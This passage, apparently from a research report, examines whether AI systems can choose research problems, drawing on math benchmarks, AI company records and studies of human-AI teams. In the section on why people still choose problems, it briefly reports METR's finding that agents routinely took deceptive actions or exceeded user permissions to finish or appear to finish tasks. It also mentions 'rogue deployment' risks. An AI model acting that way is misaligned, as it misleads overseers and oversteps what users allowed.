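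### How often models solve open problems

The unit-distance result doesn't show how often models have surprising ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed a list of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and he calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

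With extra attempts, some on larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000. Astra solved two of the five conjectures every time it tried and another two only once in three tries, so more attempts would probably solve more problems. Requiring Lean may understate a model's mathematical ability, since the model can have a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

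One of the five is a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. While studying the proof, Bloom found what he considers a more natural way to understand it.

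Models do much better on ordinary conjectures. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues drew 200 at random from recent papers. Three OpenAI models tried them in sequence, each attempting only those still unsolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and new copies of the same models accepted 84% of these. If the accepted results are correct, they settle about half the conjectures, but no specialists have checked them. Astra's success rate on Bloom's list was lower, at 3%, because the problems were harder and the checking was stricter.

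Some of the counterexamples also suggest that models can miss the point of a question. One model refuted a conjecture about groups (a type of algebraic structure) using the trivial group, which has a single element. The mathematicians who posed it had probably meant to exclude that case and forgot to say so. A person who understood why they had asked would look for a more interesting counterexample. But the models sometimes added that they had refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and many of those answers also suggested repairs. In such cases, the models may have understood the intention better than their counterexamples imply.

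Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They cite Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one. A model that writes a long proof has to come up with lemmas too, so it does some of what Litt describes, but for a problem that somebody else chose.

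### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown is possible. It linked to a written proof and a Lean version.

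The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, then set its model to work on all six that were still officially open. Neither the model nor OpenAI picked out Navier-Stokes as especially promising. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

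According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first put nearly 100 agents to work on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. OpenAI's staff, rather than the agents, seem to have made the sensible choice to start with an easier related problem.

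It is also unclear how far the agents' ideas were their own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that the pair were first with their result on the Euler equations.

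Two days after the announcement, no independent mathematician had verified the proof. Anyone can rerun the Lean check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem Clay set. The written proof is 165 pages long, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. Clay considers a solution only after it has been published for two years and gained general acceptance, so it cannot officially recognize this one before late 2028. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

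In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, which can verify a theorem but can't establish that it is worth knowing. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a database of Erdős's problems that already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to check. Tao thinks people should publish a result only if they can give a clear expert talk on it. By that standard, OpenAI's manuscripts would need hundreds of talks.

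### Where new problems come from

Tao raised another concern in September 2026. He thinks people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which could make such problems scarce. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has developed. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions.

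A solved problem can also lead to new ones. For example, Bloom expects number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in geometry. But if AI systems solve problems faster than people pose them, progress will depend more on choosing problems, the ability AI is claimed to lack.

Programs have posed mathematical questions for half a century. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred basic concepts and a few hundred rules for building new concepts and scoring how interesting they were. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Both were already famous, and critics questioned how much Lenat had steered the program. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities between properties of graphs (networks of points and links). It discarded any that failed on graphs it had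 stored, and favored those that improved on its earlier conjectures. Erdős and other mathematicians worked on Graffiti's conjectures. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one of them, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no links between them.

Graffiti counts against the premise that AI systems cannot choose relevant questions, at least within a narrow field, because respected mathematicians thought its questions worth answering. However, Fajtlowicz chose the field and the properties, and people decided which conjectures deserved attention. The program could also test its conjectures in seconds, which fits the argument that machines choose well when they can quickly check what they chose.

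### Cases from laboratory and field science

Quick checks are less common outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. In biology, people still do more of the work than they do in mathematics.

*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two AI systems for biology that were reported in *Nature* in May 2026. One of them, Google's Co-Scientist, is a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and refine them. Researchers set its aims and decide which proposals to test. In one project, it suggested existing medicines and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. One compound was more active against one line of cancer cells than against two others.

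In a separate study of liver scarring, researchers tested three drugs that Co-Scientist had recommended, and two significantly reduced scarring in small lab-grown tissue models. These are early results, and many drugs that work in such models fail in patients.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also chooses experiments. Researchers used it to study dry macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Robin suggested helping certain eye cells clear away debris. After initial experiments, it recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with one compound. The results pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, and Robin then identified two more drug candidates.

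The AI system selected experiments on a real scientific problem, and a result influenced the next choice. But the researchers had chosen the disease. The finding about the gene is a clue for further research but doesn't prove how the treatment works.

#### A result that would "be met with a shrug"

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, described trying a broader approach in a guest post for Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit, he looked for "Claude-shaped" problems, which use Claude's wide knowledge, coding and mathematics. He and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Schwartz reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. One models the lives of trees in forests, and another analyses 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations.

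The results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told Schwartz that one of them would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Claude could do the calculation, but the ecologist knew what other ecologists would care about. Schwartz has a similar limitation, since he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends simply to agree with it in fields he doesn't know.

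Schwartz concludes that people should judge what is interesting, because Claude cannot be trusted to do so. His account supports the claim about problem choice, and Anthropic published it even though it criticizes the company's own model. But it is one person's experience, and the manuscript may not have passed peer review. He also looked for problems that suited Claude, which may not be the ones a field most needs solved.

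#### Engineering without a convincing result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

The original authors knew the questions well but may have favoured their own approach, and two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The study is still useful because it reports failures, which companies mostly leave out of their announcements. It also shows that an agent can write and run all the code for a project without producing research that specialists accept.

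### Missing failures and hidden help

Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Tao points out that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, what these cost and how much the system relied on earlier work. Wood adds that the unit-distance result does not show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong. The nine mathematicians could check that proof carefully, but their check does not show how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

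Human help is just as hard to measure. Someone who tells a model to drop a bad approach may save weeks of work and not think to mention it afterwards. We know about the ecologist's contribution only because Schwartz wrote about it. Even when nobody intervenes during a run, people may have provided the crucial idea in papers the model learned from. The copied labels in First Proof show how easily such help can go unacknowledged.

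Selection can also make AI systems look less capable than they are. In all the recent cases, people chose the overall problem, but there is no sign that they had asked the system to choose one. A company that wants attention has good reason to pick a famous problem, because people already agree that it matters. If a machine chose the problem, it would take years to establish whether it was important, as it does for most problems people choose. The cases are therefore weak evidence either way about whether AI systems can choose important problems. Researchers could test this by publishing every problem a system proposes, including the dull ones, and counting how many of those problems mathematicians later work on.

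## What AI companies' records and staff surveys show

The companies that build AI models are a good place to look for evidence on whether AI can choose research problems. Their researchers use agents heavily, and the companies have a commercial reason to automate whatever they can, so they would probably be among the first to let AI choose problems if it could do so well.

### Agendas and budgets at four companies

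METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR received access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used agents. It also drew on six benchmarks and set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It combined these with public information about what AI had done in real work, and considered where evidence was conspicuously missing.

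Agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement. The argument from training predicts this pattern, because developers can easily reward an agent for a program that works but not for a wise plan.

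The finding on agendas is narrower than it sounds, because METR was mainly concerned with whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. It may have learned less about informal influence on research plans. For example, a researcher who asks a model for ten project ideas and picks one still makes the decision, but from options the model supplied. Some of this probably happens already. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that employees working with its models had produced far more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue.

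### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to choose research problems.

OpenAI's researchers delegate a great deal of work to AI agents. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

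Agents also needed help with tasks that people had already chosen. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention might change the agent's whole approach or just point it to the right file, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent's judgement was at fault.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This probably excluded some exploratory work, where judgement matters most and success is hard to define.

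OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. The list starts with deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

This fraction understates the importance of planning because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A decision to abandon a project fits into one sentence, while the code for the next project may run to thousands of lines. A company could let agents make every such decision and barely change the figure. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, though a company facing questions about control of its agents has good reason to say so.

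### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction.
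- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI can identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put that solution into use, all without a person.

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any of the work it measured.

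"Leads" therefore means something weaker here than in ordinary speech. The leader of a research group usually decides what to study, but an AI system at AL4 starts from a person's prompt, so the share could rise to 100% without Claude ever choosing a problem.

The scale could also miss progress in problem choice. AL5 combines identifying a problem with putting the solution into use without human involvement. If Claude began to choose excellent problems but a person still had to approve each release, the work would not qualify as AL5. Tracking when AI systems start choosing problems would require scoring that step separately.

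Part of the increase may come from agents doing extra work rather than taking over work that people used to lead. Anthropic's employees use Claude for some jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as cleaning up old code. Suppose people lead 100 pieces of work, and agents add 35 small ones. Agents would then lead 35 of 135, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led before. How much this affects the index depends on how Anthropic weights small jobs.

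Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model or accept an agent's confident account of its work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and says there is no standard method. A constant rating error would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could make the percentages misleading.

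### Claude's judgement in real projects

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. New employees fix faults that others have described. More experienced employees receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose their own method. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on.

By this comparison, Claude has reached the middle stage, where people supply a goal and Claude can often find the method. In May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether it succeeded. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

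One experiment shows how much Claude can do once it has a goal. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases.

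#### Better next steps when people go wrong

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly with records of its staff's work. It found 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several models read the session up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual next step was better.

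Anthropic selected moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In these, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

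A rough calculation shows how much this selection matters. Let *d* be the share of decisions at which researchers go off course. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall win rate is

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

This exceeds 50% only if *d* is above about 0.68, so the researchers would have to go off course in more than two thirds of their decisions for the model to choose better than them overall. The true threshold could differ because many decisions are neither clear detours nor strong choices, but the test doesn't support letting the model choose every next step.

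The judge also knew only where the researcher's path had led. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. TasteVal, by contrast, did run the model's experiments. Anthropic's test is still useful for comparing models, and newer ones did better. But it tests how models choose experiments within a project that a person had already chosen.

### What staff hand over and what they keep

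In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. It published the findings that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Most respondents used Claude often but said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. They kept high-level thinking, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation.

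Those answers concern much weaker models than the ones Anthropic uses now. But employees quoted in *When AI builds itself* described a similar division of labor in May 2026. One said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Another thought people's remaining advantage was seeing beyond the immediate task. Anthropic selected these remarks from internal discussions, so they don't show how many employees hold these views.

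Most of the other staff surveys are about speed, and a large speedup doesn't show whether employees still decide what to work on. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

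The figures are also unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the October estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a company assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

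METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that the models' fully autonomous work contributed less. METR saw signs that this would soon change.

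Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell what those contributions are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

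### Why people still choose the problems

People might keep choosing which problems to work on because models are worse at it, because they don't trust models to do it, or because they want to do it themselves. These explanations can all be true at once, but they imply different outcomes as models improve.

The evidence for worse judgement is the strongest. Anthropic reports this weakness in its own product, and METR found weak strategic judgement when agents were already completing weeks of engineering. The low agreement with researchers on Anthropic's TASTE test also suggests weak judgement, although disagreement isn't always error. If lack of ability is the whole explanation, we would expect companies to start letting models choose problems once they are good enough. TasteVal's rapid trend doesn't show that this is close, since every task came with a problem and a score.

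Mistrust probably contributes too. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive actions, or exceeded what the user had allowed, to finish the task or appear to. A research director could reasonably refuse to let such an agent allocate a budget, even if its ideas were good. OpenAI's researchers also vary greatly in how much they delegate. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes most of the company's researchers as using agents "more sparingly and hesitantly" than a few heavy users. But some researchers may use fewer agents because agents can do less of their work.

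These companies have handed over other important work to models they don't fully trust. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Engineers can test code and have someone review it before they accept it, but a bad research direction may take a year to fail. Even a model with excellent judgement would have trouble earning trust to choose research directions, because its track record would build up so slowly.

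There is less evidence that people want to keep choosing problems themselves. One employee in Anthropic's 2025 study said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. In 2026, another said that on days when everything works well, they feel that nothing they do matters. People who feel this way might keep choosing problems even if a model chose better ones. But company policy may matter more than individual feelings. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but wants it to work under human supervision.

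Competition makes such a preference expensive. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people keep a share *f* of the work and agents do the rest *s* times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Anthropic suggests that setting direction may be less than a tenth of the work. Suppose it is 5%, and agents do everything else ten times faster. The company then works about 6.9 times faster, and setting direction takes up about a third of its time. Even if agents did their part instantly, the company would work at most 20 times faster. The faster agents become, the more a company could gain by letting them set direction too, or by pressing its researchers to decide faster.

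None of these records can fully distinguish between the three explanations, because they show what people delegated, not what would have happened if they had delegated more. A company could find out by giving agents a small part of its computing budget for projects they choose, then comparing the results with those of projects chosen by researchers. If the agents' projects did as well and the company still had researchers choose the projects, lack of ability would no longer explain why.

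## Studies of people supervising AI

People at AI companies still choose the research problems, but that doesn't show that their choices improve the results. The case for human stewardship depends on human judgement improving an AI system's work. Testing this requires comparing the results of a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

### People, AI systems and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

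They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary). If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

Those experiments are now history, since few of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with generative AI only and found the same pattern:

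| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The new figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most never tested the AI system alone. Excluding the most unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

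#### Knowing when to overrule

The losses seem to come mainly from people overruling AI systems at the wrong times. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI system (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

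Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study. The AI system was right 73% of the time in both. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy. With the AI they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy. With the AI they reached 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes it made per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

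A simple formula shows what a supervisor has to achieve:

combined accuracy = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

Suppose an AI system has accuracy *a*, and its supervisor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The supervisor improves accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the system is right 73% of the time, the supervisor must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95% accuracy, the threshold is 19. A supervisor who spoils one right answer in 20 would then have to correct 95% of the mistakes to break even.

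Supervision therefore gets harder as AI systems improve, even if the supervisor's skill stays the same. But the formula counts all mistakes equally, so it can't show whether a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy also prevents a mistake that would kill a patient.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use a language model as well as conventional resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently made little use of its abilities.

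#### Creation and decision tasks

In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI lowered performance on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination seemed to help (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results involved creation, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

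Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks let people and AI do different parts of the work. A person might have the idea for a picture while the AI system fills in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to reconcile the two answers. The 2026 results fit this explanation, since combinations did better when people and AI had separate subtasks. However, Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with separate subtasks may have differed in other ways.

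Research includes both creation tasks, such as writing a proposal, and decision tasks, such as picking one of five proposals from an agent. In the usual plan for stewardship, agents produce options and people choose among them, so people get the kind of task on which human-AI combinations have done worse. But most tasks in these experiments had clear answers, and none of the results above concern the choice of research problems. The closest evidence is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's comparison, in which safety agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

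### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Someone reviewing five research ideas from an agent might accept a bad one, or might never think of a better one that the agent didn't list.

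*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians respond to bad AI advice. The 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

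The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. So the model's errors made the physicians considerably less accurate, though they didn't simply copy its answers.

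No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the loss of good advice. GPT-4o's age matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors and were testing the physicians. But real advice from a good model is wrong much less than half the time. Physicians might check it less carefully after a long run of right answers, but the trial was too short to test this.

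*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study in which medical experts made their own estimates from tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched to the AI's side of a medically important threshold, so forming an opinion first evidently doesn't stop people from giving it up. The experts corrected a mistake in 29 of the 67 and abandoned a right answer in 38. That difference could easily be chance, but the advice clearly didn't improve these decisions much.

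### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may do worse when it isn't available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI system marks suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, the date of a procedure determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared non-AI procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

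The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

#### Objections to the Polish study

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI system, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the fall. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

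Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the workload problem and explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the procedure was unknown in 37% of cases. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen by chance alone if those earlier rates had been unusually high.

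The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the original 28.4%. The system may have only partly made up for reduced attention, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In a reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating.

#### A Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted how many of the trial's 5,013 colonoscopies were ones in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

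| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group found polyps at a significantly different rate after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The Polish study's ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

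The results may also differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI system is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They think this shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when AI fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

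### How researchers acquire taste

Spotting a polyp is a recognition task that a doctor gets thousands of chances to practise. Research taste is harder to acquire because the feedback is slower and less clear. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only when their field has stable patterns and they get enough practice and feedback to learn them.

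Choosing experiments can meet those conditions. Someone who sees the results of five small experiments a week will have seen about 2,500 after ten years. That is a similar order of experience to the 6,000 past comparisons Wen and colleagues used to teach a model to predict which research ideas would work. Choosing problems provides far fewer examples. A researcher who starts one major project every two years will start five in ten years, and may not know for another decade which ones mattered.

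Apprenticeship partly makes up for this by letting beginners draw on other people's experience. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 Nobel laureates who did their prize-winning research in the United States had worked under an older laureate. They said they had learned standards and ways of thinking more than facts. But outstanding students also seek out the best supervisors, so the figure doesn't show how much the supervisors taught them. Even experienced researchers may not share a standard to pass on, since those in Anthropic's *TASTE* test often disagreed about which proposals were better.

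Routine work is probably part of the training too. Like Collins and Thorne's laser builders, a junior researcher who runs the experiments learns things that nobody writes down, such as how often results are flukes and which instruments are unreliable. The best participants in TasteVal probably learned to repeat their training runs after being fooled by a few flukes.

If AI agents take over research work, fewer people may acquire the judgement needed to supervise them. The shortage would appear only years later, when today's senior researchers retire. This is conjecture, because agents have not been doing substantial research long enough for anyone to measure the effect.

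Agents could also help beginners develop taste. A beginner who no longer has to write code can choose more experiments and see more results in a month, and taste seems to need that practice. The benefit probably depends on whether the beginner predicts results and investigates surprises or just approves what the agent proposes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office-type work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

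The colonoscopy trials provide little evidence on this, since none of their doctors learned the job with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 procedures. They found more polyps with AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients. Some did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a lasting change in either direction.

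### When supervision adds value

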